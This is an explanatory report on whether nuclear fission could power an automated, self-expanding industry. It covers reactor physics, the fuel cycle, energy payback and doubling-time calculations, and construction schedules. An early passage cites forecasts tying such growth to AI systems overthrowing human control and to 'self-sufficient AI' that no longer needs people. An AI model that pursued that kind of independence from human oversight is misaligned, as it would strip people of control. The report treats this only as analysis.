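# Nuclear fission as a power source for autonomously growing industry

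## What fission is and what a self-expanding industry would need from it

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus, usually uranium, into lighter ones and releases heat. Nuclear power stations have turned that heat into electricity since the mid-1950s and now supply about 9% of the world's total. People do the work at every stage, from mining the ore to running the reactor. A newer question is whether fission could power an autonomously growing industry, which does not exist yet but would be a set of automated mines, factories and power plants that can build more of itself without human labour.

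The question comes from forecasts of what advanced AI would do to the physical economy. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough. They argue that once AI can direct robots well enough to replace manual workers, robot factories can build more robot factories, and output compounds. With present-day physical technology, they expect the stock of robots to double at first in about a year, or in "a few years" in the more cautious wording of their appendix. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturing in 2022, which produced roughly half the value of its own physical capital. If all that output were new factories, the capital stock would double in about two years, and they shorten this figure to allow for better management by AI. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative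 AI*, likewise equate full automation of production with machines that can replicate themselves.

Davidson and Hadshar also link the speed of this growth to the danger that AI systems overthrow human control, since many of the routes they consider involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a demanding standard, "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems with their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots that could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died of a plague. Such systems would have to keep their own power plants running, so power supply is one of the things that determines how long AI systems would need people.

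The power supply also has to grow as fast as the rest of the industry. A NASA summer study, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), worked through an early example, a 100-ton automated factory on the Moon that makes 100 tons of its own components a year. After a year of setup, its doubling time (the time it takes to become twice as large) is one year, which gives the equivalent of 16 factories after five working years and 1,024 after eleven. The first factory needs about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting the same work, put the generating capacity after thousand-fold growth at 2 gigawatts, or about two large reactors. The lunar design used solar cells. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, lists nuclear plants, solar panels and batteries as the replacements for fossil fuels in an automated economy if it gave them up.

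### From nucleus to turbine

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in mass. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily when it absorbs a slow neutron. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually breaks into two fragments and releases two or three new neutrons. *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, gives the average as 2.45. If exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate, a state engineers call criticality. The others leak out of the core or are absorbed by material that does not split.

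Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently. A moderator, a material made of light atoms, slows them through collisions. Most reactors use ordinary water, which also absorbs some neutrons, so their fuel needs a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer, so reactors with those moderators can run on natural uranium.

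Control depends on the 0.66% of neutrons that are released late, by the radioactive decay of certain fission fragments. They slow changes in the neutron population enough for a control system to slide neutron-absorbing rods into or out of the core. Without them, any imbalance would make the population soar or collapse almost at once. Commercial reactors also partly correct themselves, because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, which slows the reaction.

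About 85% of the energy first appears as the motion of the two fragments, which heat the solid fuel as they stop within a microscopic distance. After that, a nuclear plant works much as a coal plant does. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, water at about 325°C and 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where water in a separate circuit boils. The steam drives a turbine, which drives an electric generator. Roughly two thirds of the heat ends up in a river, the sea or the air above a cooling tower.

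The core of such a plant, at 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity (1 GWe), might hold 51,000 fuel rods and over 18 million ceramic pellets, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors*. The core sits inside a steel pressure vessel, and each steam generator weighs up to 800 tonnes. The containment, typically a metre of concrete and steel, surrounds the whole assembly and protects the reactor from intrusion and the surroundings from radiation.

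A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission fragments go on decaying. When the cooling failed at Fukushima in 2011, an hour after shutdown, the fuel was still producing about 1.5% of its full-power heat. In a 1 GWe reactor, that would be about 45 megawatts of heat. An automated operator, like a human one, would have to keep cooling the reactor after shutdown.

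### The energy in a kilogram of uranium

Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, while burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting them all would yield about 82 terajoules, over three million times the heat from a kilogram of hard coal.

An ordinary reactor gets far less than this from a kilogram of uranium as it comes from the mine. Some of the uranium-235 never reaches the fuel, and some is still there when the fuel comes out. Against that, the reactor turns a little uranium-238 into plutonium and splits part of it. By the reckoning of the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, about 0.6% of the original uranium undergoes fission in the end. The sum is then short:

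- heat: 82,000 GJ × 0.006 ≈ 490 GJ per kilogram
- electricity at 33% efficiency: about 160 GJ, or 45,000 kWh

The World Nuclear Association's *Heat Values of Various Fuels* gives 500 GJ of heat for the same kilogram. A kilogram of hard coal, at 25 MJ and the same efficiency, yields a little over 2 kWh, so uranium yields about 20,000 times as much electricity in practice. A rough check is to divide the 2025 output of the world's reactors by the uranium they need each year, which is about 70,000 tonnes according to the World Nuclear Association's *Appendix 1* on demand for fuel services. The result is nearly 39,000 kWh per kilogram.

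### The fuel stages

Uranium passes through six stages. The quantities below are the World Nuclear Association's typical figures for a 1 GWe reactor running at full power for a year.

1. Mine: miners extract between 20,000 and 400,000 tonnes of ore, and a mill separates from it a concentrate containing 211 tonnes of uranium.
2. Conversion: a chemical plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures.
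3. Enrichment: thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges exploit the 1% difference in mass between the isotopes to produce 24 tonnes of uranium with 4.5% uranium-235.
4. Fabrication: a factory converts this product to an oxide, bakes it into pellets, seals the pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies.
5. Reactor: the assemblies spend about three years in the core, and operators replace roughly a third of them at each refuelling.
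6. Spent fuel: the used assemblies go into storage, and later either to a reprocessing plant, which recovers uranium and plutonium, or to permanent disposal.

The reactor's yearly fuel weighs under 28 tonnes as oxide, while a coal plant with the same output and efficiency would burn nearly 4 million tonnes of coal a year. To start, however, a new reactor needs a full first core of about 75 tonnes of enriched uranium, three times what it will use in a normal year.

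### The present fleet

Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of the world's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026, updated September). Their share has fallen from around 17% in the mid-1990s because total electricity supply has grown faster than nuclear output. Among reactors that generated electricity during the year, the average capacity factor, which is actual output as a percentage of what the same reactors would produce at full power all year, was 83.7%, with no general decline among older plants. Dividing total output by the capacity of the whole operable fleet, 400 GWe, gives about 77%.

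World net nuclear capacity rose only from 398 to 400 GWe during 2025, a pace at which doubling would take roughly a century or more. Some governments have endorsed a goal of tripling capacity between 2020 and 2050, which implies a doubling time of about 19 years. The World Nuclear Association estimates that even this would require construction starts to reach around six times their current rate by the mid-2030s. In the industrial forecasts, industry doubles in a year or a few years.

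### Payback and construction

Energy payback time is the time a power plant must run to deliver as much energy as its construction consumed. Suppose, for illustration, that building a 1 GWe reactor takes 4 terawatt-hours. At today's average capacity factor, the reactor delivers 7.3 terawatt-hours a year, so its energy payback time is between six and seven months. A reader's comment on *the industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar's note as posted on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to a solar-powered factory. The factory must gather enough energy to make its daughter factory's panels, which limits how quickly it can reproduce.

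Construction time, measured from the first structural concrete to the first grid connection, is separate from payback time. During construction, the plant consumes energy and materials but produces no electricity. Of the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163. At those speeds, even a reactor with a payback time of half a year would deliver its first electricity five or thirteen years after the first concrete.

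### Closure and the missing part

Closure is the share of its parts and materials that a growing industry can make for itself. At full closure, it imports nothing. A workshop that can make every part of its lathes except the ball bearings and control chips has high closure, but it still cannot make a working lathe without importing those parts.

The *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* study divides the requirement into matter, energy and information. The system has to make all its own materials and parts, generate enough usable power, and direct the whole process. It must do all of this in sufficient quantity and fast enough. The engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* extends full closure to every component and every tool used to make the components. Reactors would help supply the energy, but the industry would also have to make the reactors' parts, their fuel and the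 equipment for the fuel plants.

The last few percent of closure are the hardest to achieve. According to earlier work that the NASA team reviewed, particular kinds of manufacturing in space could reach 90–96% closure, with the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and precision instruments, imported from Earth. The team then calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain its chemical elements. Over 90% closure required between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure required 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84-element composition of American industry. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, also judge nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure, because chip-making needs heavy,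 complex equipment. They warn that imports grow with the industry. At 99% closure, an industry that builds 100,000 tonnes of new plant in its first year imports 1,000 tonnes that year, and ten doublings later it imports over a million tonnes a year.

A percentage by mass can therefore mislead. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, points out that a factory that makes 99% of its mass locally can still depend completely on the final 1% of electronics, seals or catalysts. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) proposes counting constituent parts or assembly steps instead. By that measure, a robot that only assembles modules containing microprocessors hardly replicates itself, because so much of the manufacturing effort has already gone into the modules.

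The uranium in a 1 GWe core weighs less than a tenth as much as one large steam generator. An industry that could build the entire plant except the fuel would make well above 99% of it by mass but generate no electricity. The zirconium in the fuel tubes must be almost free of hafnium, which absorbs neutrons and normally occurs with zirconium in nature. A new reactor with fresh fuel also needs a neutron source to start the reaction, usually beryllium mixed with polonium, radium or a similar emitter.

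An industry can stockpile what it imports, and stockpiling works unusually well for uranium because it is so energy-dense. Turyshev calculates that a reactor producing 95.5 megawatts of heat for an off-world settlement would fission only about 37 kilograms of fuel a year, although the loaded core would weigh more. Long-lived imported cores could support such a settlement for decades, but it would still depend on imports. A growing fleet would use up a reserve much faster. If a fleet started with one reactor and doubled every year, a supply that could run one reactor for a century would run out during the seventh year, even without counting the extra uranium in each reactor's first core.

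### Two first impressions

Fission looks well suited to running factories. A reactor runs through the night and the winter, usually goes 12 to 24 months between refuellings, and needs so little fuel by weight that an industry could store a long-lasting supply near the plant.

The nuclear fuel supply chain looks poorly suited to self-reproduction. Uranium is mined at many sites, but only a limited number of plants carry out the later stages. In *A guide* to the fuel cycle for World Nuclear News, Maden describes how uranium from Australia might pass through Canada for conversion, Britain for enrichment and Sweden for fabrication before it reaches a reactor in South Africa. An industry with full closure would have to reproduce that whole sequence and the factories that equip it. The later stages are concentrated partly because the plants are large and highly specialised. Maden also points to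 international controls that keep enrichment in few hands because the same technology can produce material for weapons. An automated industry would face the same technical demands, but its exposure to the controls would depend on what governments allowed.

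## How fast fission power could double

A fleet of power plants that supplies the energy for its own expansion must generate that energy before using it, which limits how fast the fleet can grow however capable the machines that build it. The limit depends on the energy payback time, the construction time and the reinvested share (the fraction of the fleet's output used to build more power capacity). On the lower estimates of payback time, the energy limit would allow a fission fleet to double in about a year, even if each reactor took five years to build. Doubling in weeks, which one recent analysis considers possible for solar power, would require a very different kind of reactor.

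### The growth bound

Suppose first that a plant starts generating as soon as its builders have spent the energy it costs. Let p be the payback time in years and f the reinvested share. Each year the fleet puts a fraction f of its output into construction, and each new plant costs p years of its own output. The fleet therefore grows at a yearly rate of

g = f/p

Even if the fleet reinvests everything, its growth rate g cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the payback time. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. A payback time of half a year would allow a growth rate of 2 per year and a doubling time of about four months.

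Real plants absorb energy long before they generate any. Suppose that construction takes T years and uses energy at an even rate. In a fleet that grows steadily, capacity multiplies by e^(gT) over one construction time. All the plants that will make up this increase are already under construction, so the unfinished capacity is e^(gT) − 1 times the operating capacity. Each unfinished plant uses energy at p/T times the rate at which a finished one produces it. The energy that goes into construction has to equal the reinvested share of output:

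(p/T) × (e^(gT) − 1) = f

Solving for g gives

g = ln(1 + fT/p)/T

When T is very short, this reduces to f/p. When T is much longer than p, the result depends only logarithmically on the payback time, so an error in the payback estimate affects it less than it would affect f/p.

The World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment* has figures for a worked example. It puts the energy needed to set up a 1 GWe reactor at 3.1 petajoules (PJ, or 10¹⁵ joules) and the reactor's output at 27 PJ of electricity a year. The payback time is 3.1/27 = 0.115 years, or six weeks. With no construction delay, a fleet that reinvested everything could double in 29 days. With a construction time of five years, which the faster builders now roughly achieve, the results are:

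- f = 1: g = ln(1 + 43.5)/5 = 0.76 per year, and the doubling time is 0.9 years
- f = 0.1: g = ln(1 + 4.35)/5 = 0.34 per year, and the doubling time is 2.1 years

A solar farm with payback and construction times of one year each would double in 1.0 years at f = 1 and in 7.3 years at f = 0.1. Fission's advantage is much larger at f = 0.1 because reactor construction time matters less when growth is slower, while building another solar farm still takes a full year of the first farm's output, drawn from only a tenth of its production.

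Because each reactor takes five years to build, a fleet could double in 11 months only if many reactors were under construction at once. There would be about 44 under construction for every one in operation at f = 1, and more than four at f = 0.1. The formula assumes that the construction programme is already running at full size. If a fleet began with one reactor and none under construction, its second would not be finished for five years.

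The bound therefore accounts only for energy. One working reactor may generate enough energy to build 44 others, but 44 building sites also need cranes, forges, robots, skills and pressure vessels. An industry could not reinvest all its electricity in power plants either, since its mines, factories and computers need electricity too, so f = 1 is an upper limit. A value nearer 0.1 leaves most of the output for everything else the industry has to build.

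### What a reactor costs in energy

The six-week payback time comes from dividing 3.1 PJ of primary energy, meaning the heat content of the fuels that went into construction, by the reactor's 27 PJ of electricity. The calculation counts electricity used in construction as the heat a power station needs to generate it at 33% efficiency, so each kilowatt-hour counts as 10.8 megajoules instead of 3.6 (Slesser 1978, *Energy Analysis*). Applying the same convention to the reactor's output would raise 27 PJ to about 82 PJ and shorten the payback time to two weeks.

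For an industry that runs entirely on electricity, the mixed calculation is a fair approximation. It overstates the energy needed for inputs that were already electrical, but some processes that now burn fuel would need more than a joule of electricity to replace a joule of heat. Making iron with hydrogen, for example, loses energy when electricity splits the water.

The World Nuclear Association checks its figure for construction energy against the energy needed to produce a reactor's materials. An older pressurized water reactor contains about 75,000 cubic metres of concrete and 36,000 tonnes of metal per GWe. At 3 gigajoules per cubic metre and 60 gigajoules per tonne, the concrete takes 0.2 PJ to produce and the metal takes 2.2 PJ. The totals for four reactor designs range from 2.2 to 3.2 PJ, and the association estimates that materials account for 95% of the energy used in construction.

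The 3.1 PJ includes the enrichment of the first core but not the mining, conversion or fabrication of its fuel. Based on the association's figures, those stages would add roughly 0.3 PJ, or four days of the reactor's output. Once the reactor is running, fuel, operation and waste storage take about 0.3 PJ a year, a little over 1% of what it generates.

Other estimates are much higher. The association lists 13.6 PJ from Chapman in 1975, 14.8 PJ from Held and colleagues in 1977 and 24.1 PJ from Perry and colleagues in the same year, all for a 1 GWe plant. It also cites a payback time of three months from Voss in 2002. The 4 terawatt-hours (14.4 PJ) in the earlier illustration of payback belong with the older figures. With a construction time of five years, the estimates lead to these doubling times:

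| Estimate | Payback time | Doubling time, f = 1 | Doubling time, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association, 3.1 PJ | 6 weeks | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Voss | 3 months | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Chapman, 13.6 PJ | 6 months | 1.4 years | 5.0 years |
| Perry and colleagues, 24.1 PJ | 11 months | 1.8 years | 7.8 years |

Raising the estimate of construction energy eightfold only doubles the shortest possible doubling time but nearly quadruples the doubling time at f = 0.1. The choice of estimate therefore matters most for an industry that can spare little of its power.

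The gap probably comes from the energy used after the steel and concrete are made, since the quantity of these materials does not explain it. *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce 2008), a critical paper, gives 36,000 tonnes of steel and 480,000 tonnes of concrete for a 1.1 GW plant. At the World Nuclear Association's figures for energy per tonne, making these materials takes about 2.6 PJ per GWe, well within the low range. Several studies instead estimate the energy to build a plant by multiplying its price by the average energy used per unit of money, which includes machining, instruments, engineering and services. Pearce prefers this method because a tally of materials omits the energy used to make complex, high-specification components in small numbers.

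Neither method quite suits an industry without human workers. A materials tally probably leaves out too much precision manufacturing. A price-based estimate includes some of the energy that employees and investors use at home, because the price covers wages, interest and profit. The robots and computers that replaced the workers would also need energy, but no one has estimated how much they would use to build a reactor. For such an industry, 3 PJ is best treated as a low estimate.

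### The dispute over net energy

People have long asked whether nuclear power yields any surplus energy while it expands. Interest in energy accounting surged after oil prices rose in 1973, and the United States passed a law requiring a net energy analysis before the government funded major energy research, although specialists had not yet agreed on what net energy meant. Slesser recalls that some people seized on any numbers unfavorable to nuclear power, and that some bad numbers were circulating by early 1974 and continued to circulate. A federation of research institutes then brought 24 people together in Sweden for a week to settle the conventions.

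Slesser describes three ways to count uranium in an energy analysis: as a material with no energy value, as the heat a reactor captures from it, or as all the energy its fission could release. The choice changes the gross energy attributed to a kilowatt-hour but not the net energy. For uranium, a growth calculation counts as input only the energy that people or machines use to obtain and process it.

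Many studies report the energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a plant delivers over its life divided by the energy spent on it, but they don't all define the ratio the same way. Norway and Cavalié (2026) show in *What Do EROIs Measure?* that some versions measure the surplus left for society and others measure the internal efficiency of production, depending on how they treat energy that a plant takes from its own output or from outside.

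According to the World Nuclear Association, many studies in the 1970s seem to have assumed that a rapid nuclear expansion would cause a temporary energy deficit. Under the growth formula, a fleet growing at rate g has to reinvest a share f = (p/T)(e^(gT) − 1) of its output, and it uses more energy than it produces when f exceeds 1. In *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) define the critical growth rate as the rate at which a growing group of plants yields no net energy. They also identify a lower, optimum rate that yields the most net energy. Above the critical rate, a technology can look like an energy sink even though each plant produces many times the energy invested in it.

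In *The Net-Energy Yield of Nuclear Power* (1988), Tyner, Costanza and Fowler asked whether a large nuclear system could replicate itself, meet its own energy needs and leave enough for the rest of society. They modelled a programme that starts one 1,000-megawatt plant every month for 100 years. In the main example, each plant takes eight years to build and runs for 30. Under their most optimistic assumptions, the 360 plants in continuous operation yielded an average of 3.27 quads a year (a quad is 10¹⁵ British thermal units, or about 1,055 PJ), compared with gross energy use of roughly 70 quads at the time. Under their other assumptions, the net yield was negligible or negative.

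This bleak result comes mostly from the accounting and has little to do with growth, since the modelled fleet stops growing once retirements match completions. Tyner and his co-authors estimated energy inputs by multiplying every cost, including wages, taxes, interest and power lines, by the energy that the American economy used per dollar. At $2,000 per kilowatt and the 1982 ratio of 21,436 British thermal units per dollar, a 1 GWe plant comes to about 45 PJ before interest, some 15 times the World Nuclear Association's figure. They also assumed that the whole system would run at only 40–60% of capacity, because nuclear plants would have to cover peaks in demand and provide their own backup.

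The paper argues that everyone who receives money from a nuclear project eventually exchanges it for goods that took energy to make. That is a defensible way to judge what a power source can support in a human society, although much of the spending on food and housing would happen whether or not anyone built reactors. An autonomously growing industry would pay no wages or interest, and factories that ran around the clock would need less spare capacity for peaks. The same paper reports that wind power also fails to produce net energy.

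Pearce revived the argument under the name of cannibalism. He calculates that for nuclear power to replace most fossil fuel and meet growing demand, capacity would have to rise from 349 GW in 2010 to about 18,800 GW in 2050, or by 10.5% a year. The existing plants have to supply the energy to build each year's new ones. In his model, no surplus is left when the growth rate equals 1 divided by the payback time, as with a payback time of five years and growth of 20% a year. His example of a ten-year payback time for nuclear power limits growth to 10% a year, just below the required rate. He applies the same reasoning to greenhouse gases, his main concern.

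The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the ten-year payback time. That figure comes from Storm van Leeuwen's 1985 work, which gave ranges for ore with 0.1% uranium of 1.5 to 12 years with Europe's mix of energy sources and 5.5 to 92 years with that of the United States. American plants then enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which used 2,400 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. Centrifuges, which have since replaced diffusion, use about 50. Pearce's payback time also covers the whole life cycle, including decades of fuel and the eventual dismantling, as if the fleet had to supply all that energy when the plant was new. Even on that basis, the World Nuclear Association's total of 23 PJ over 60 years equals only ten months of a plant's output.

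A fleet growing by 10.5% a year, with plants that take five years to build, would have to put 1.5% of its output into construction alone on the association's figures, or about 12% on Perry's. Growth at that rate would consume the fleet's entire output only if the payback time approached eight years.

The association also disputes Storm van Leeuwen's mining estimates. It says his method implies that the Rössing mine in Namibia uses 69 PJ a year, more than the whole country uses, whereas the mine reports about 1 PJ. The association may have an interest in the matter, but the comparison with national energy use is hard to dismiss. Although Rössing's ore contains only 0.02% uranium, producing a year's uranium for a 1 GWe reactor would take less than 1% of the reactor's output at the mine's reported energy use per tonne. Pearce (2012), in *Limitations of Nuclear Power as a Sustainable Energy Source*,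 still regards cannibalism as a serious obstacle. He recommends using centrifuges, the richest ores and waste heat, and calls for life-cycle studies without industry support.

Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, reached the opposite conclusion, that nuclear capacity could grow much faster than wind or solar. Their model resembles the formula above but also subtracts retired plants. With 20% of net output reinvested, a payback time of 0.11 years and a construction time of six years, nuclear capacity doubles in 1.5 years. The simpler formula gives 1.7 years for the same inputs. Wind takes 28.5 years to double and solar panels take 82.9.

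The solar result is out of date. It uses data from before 2002, mostly for Japan, with an energy payback time of 4.76 years. At 20% reinvestment, such a system takes almost 24 years to supply the energy for a copy of itself, by which time it is near the end of its assumed 30-year life. With a payback time of one year, the same equations give a doubling time of about five years.

Their point about timing has lasted better. Coal and wind had the same EROI of 6 in their data, but coal capacity could double faster, in 1.3 years, because most of coal's energy input goes into mining and transport while the plant runs, whereas most of wind's is needed before the turbine starts running. *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, a later version of the analysis, uses this difference to argue against static measures, which treat all energy inputs alike regardless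 of when they occur. Nuclear power is closer to coal in this respect, since building a plant takes only about 0.4% of the energy it produces over its lifetime.

### A solar system designed to reproduce

Present-day solar farms may be too easy a comparison. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, has published a series of estimates of how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Forethought summarises the main result as the economy doubling about once a year. In 2026 Binder extended the series to the physical limits on energy production.

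He starts from American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. For each sector, he calculates how long its equipment would have to run to produce enough output to replace itself, including all indirect inputs. He assumes that robots and computers replace workers and that factories run at emergency rates. No economy can grow faster than 1 divided by the longest of these payback times. The 2017 electric power sector has a payback time of about a month. If the economy gives up fossil fuels and builds its power sector from today's large solar farms, that payback time rises to 1.6 years, far longer than any other sector's. The maximum growth rate of the whole economy then falls from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, and its doubling time rises from about 7 months to 17.

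Fission might relax that limit. Reactors with a six-week payback time and five-year construction could grow at up to 0.76 per year, faster than Binder's solar-powered economy but slower than the one that still burns fossil fuels. This comparison makes fission look somewhat better than it should, because input-output tables capture more indirect inputs than a tally of steel and concrete. Binder also says published energy payback times are around a year across present-day methods, which is closer to Perry's estimate for a reactor than to six weeks.

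Binder next redesigns solar power for speed. Much of an ordinary panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In a fleet that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors, so he designs everything for one year of service. The panel becomes a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, unrolls over the ground and is held down by steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, made of perovskite, a class of crystals that capture sunlight in very thin films. Aluminium lines carry the power to the factories, and at night it comes from batteries that turn iron ore into iron and back.

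With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, this system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and a rapidly growing economy cannot spread that energy over decades. Including the factories raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for the time needed to build them and process materials raises it to 16 days. Binder's correction for factory building times assumes, like the growth formula, that construction absorbs energy evenly. Four versions of the system, with and without storage and long-distance lines, double in 9 to 23 days. If the factories were as capital-intensive as today's, the version with storage and long-distance lines would take about 32 days to double, before allowing for delays.

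These are limits on energy production, and Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. No one yet makes the perovskite cells at the necessary scale. The battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. An AI model sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and could hold the economy back more than power does. In Binder's model of the 2017 economy, making energy free raises maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

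Binder discusses fission only briefly. He accepts that solar, fossil and nuclear power all have payback times of days to weeks at the physical limit, but he sets fission aside because it needs large individual facilities whose long construction times would cause substantial delays. At the growth rates he has in mind, this objection is decisive for reactors as people build them now. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, energy spent five years before a reactor starts could instead have gone into more than a hundred successive doublings. But he compares a solar panel stripped down for one year of use with a reactor that nobody has redesigned for the same purpose.

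### How short construction would have to become

Fission can match present-day solar without improving on these figures. If both reinvest everything, reactors with a six-week payback time keep pace with the one-year solar farm as long as they take no more than about 5.6 years to build. At 10% reinvestment, they would keep pace even if they took several decades to build. With Perry's higher estimate, reactors built in five years would double in 7.8 years at 10% reinvestment, slightly slower than the solar farm's 7.3 years.

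Today's reactors couldn't double as fast as Binder's minimal solar system even if they took no time to build, because their payback time alone makes each doubling take at least 29 days. Builders would have to finish a reactor in about nine days to match even the slower, 32-day version.

Building a reactor would therefore also have to take much less energy. Binder's figures for the energy needed to make ordinary steel and concrete, 13 and 0.8 gigajoules per tonne, are lower than the World Nuclear Association's. At Binder's figures, the materials for the older pressurized water reactor take 0.6 PJ, or eight days of the reactor's output. The first core adds about five days. With a payback time of two weeks, construction would have to take about three weeks for the fleet to double in 16 days. This estimate favours fission because it treats all the metal as plain steel and omits the factories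 that make the reactor parts and the fuel.

The forecasts of an industry that doubles in about a year set a less extreme target. The table uses the six-week payback time throughout.

| Construction time | Doubling time, f = 1 | Doubling time, f = 0.1 | Share of output needed to double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | impossible |
| 5 years | 11 months | 2.1 years | 71% |
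| 3 years | 8 months | 1.6 years | 27% |
| 1 year | 4 months | 1.1 years | 11% |
| 1 month | 39 days | 10 months | 8% |

Most of the benefit of faster construction comes from shortening it from five years to one. If fission power doubled every year, that would reduce the share of electricity used to build new reactors from 71% to 11%, and the number of reactors under construction for each one in operation from 31 to one. Shortening construction further, from a year to a month, would save only another 3% of output.

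## How large reactors are built and what takes the time

Most of a five-year reactor project is spent putting up a very large and complicated building. At Zhangzhou 2, a 1.1 GWe pressurized water reactor in south-eastern China, crews poured the first structural concrete in September 2020 and began hot testing, the main trial run before fuel is loaded, in April 2025, according to *Nuclear power in 2025, part 2*, Wagner's (2026) survey of reactor projects in Asia. The work before hot testing took 55 of the project's 62 months, and testing, fuel loading and start-up took the other seven. To cut construction time to a year or two, automation would mainly have to speed up the work with concrete, steel, pipes and cables.

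### Before the clock starts

The 62 months don't include the time before the first concrete was poured. A regulator has to approve the design and the site, which can take as long as a fast build. The company behind Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in the US state of Georgia, applied for its licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The company that owns Zhangzhou was founded in 2011 and received its construction licences in October 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese reactor enters commercial operation*. Construction of unit 1 began a week later, so the site must have been ready.

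While the paperwork proceeds, crews level the ground and dig down to rock or firm soil. For a pair of reactors at Bailong in southern China, crews had dug a pit 12.2 metres deep and removed 66,000 cubic metres of earth by the end of March 2025, about seven months after the government approved the project. An automated industry that built many reactors on similar sites could do this work well ahead of time, so it would add little to construction time, though it would still take machines and energy.

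### Concrete, steel and heavy equipment

Construction time begins with the base slab, several metres of reinforced concrete that carry the reactor building. At Hinkley Point C in England, crews poured the first structural concrete in December 2018 and finished the first reactor's base in June 2019 with a five-day pour of 9,000 cubic metres. Chinese crews can be quicker. At Lufeng 1, construction began in February 2025, the lower section of the containment was in place by April, and a 990-tonne prefabricated module followed in September.

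Lufeng 1 is a CAP1000, the Chinese version of the American AP1000. Both have a free-standing steel shell inside a concrete building, whereas many other designs line the inside of the concrete wall with steel. In either case, crews build the walls in rings or layers around densely packed inner rooms. Construction of Haiyang 3, another CAP1000, started in July 2022, and crews finished the structure of its nuclear island, the group of buildings around the reactor, 39 months later, in October 2025. Wagner expects the reactor to be complete in 2027.

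Cranes lower the reactor vessel onto its supports and set the steam generators beside it long before the structure is finished. Welders then connect them to the coolant pumps with thick pipes, forming closed loops. At Lianjiang 1, where construction started in September 2023, the vessel arrived in February 2025 and both steam generators were in place by the end of October. The welds must hold water at 150 times atmospheric pressure for decades, so welders build them up layer by layer, and inspectors examine them with X-rays or ultrasound.

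In the last large block of work, electricians and pipefitters install smaller pipes, ventilation ducts, instruments and more than a thousand kilometres of cable. Cables for duplicate safety systems have to follow separate routes so that one fire cannot disable both. In 2021 American inspectors found cable work at Vogtle 3 that broke the separation rules, and crews had to correct it when the plant was supposedly close to completion.

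The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. The durations below are rough, assume a build of about five years, and come mostly from milestone dates at Chinese sites.

| Stage | Rough duration | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation | 6–18 months | Yes, but before the clock starts |
| Base slab | 2–6 months | Yes |
| Containment and inner structures | 2.5–3.5 years | Yes, until the heavy equipment has a place to go |
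| Vessel, steam generators and loops | 8–12 months, during the structural work | Yes |
| Pipes, cables and instruments | 2 years or more, partly during the structural work | Usually in the last year before testing |
| Cold and hot tests | 4–9 months | Yes |
| Fuel loading to grid connection | 6–10 weeks | Yes |
| Rise to full power | 1–4 months, sometimes a year | After the clock stops |

The stages overlap. At Changjiang 3, cold tests started in April 2025, three months before crews completed the containment building. The reactor did not reach the grid until 1 August 2026, more than a year after the building was completed (World Nuclear News, *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*).

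### Testing and start-up

Operators start with cold tests, in which they run the reactor and auxiliary systems together, mainly to check that the primary circuit does not leak, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of second Taipingling unit completed*. At Rooppur 1, a Russian-designed reactor in Bangladesh, they raised the pressure to 24.5 megapascals, about 240 times atmospheric pressure and roughly 1.5 times the reactor's operating pressure.

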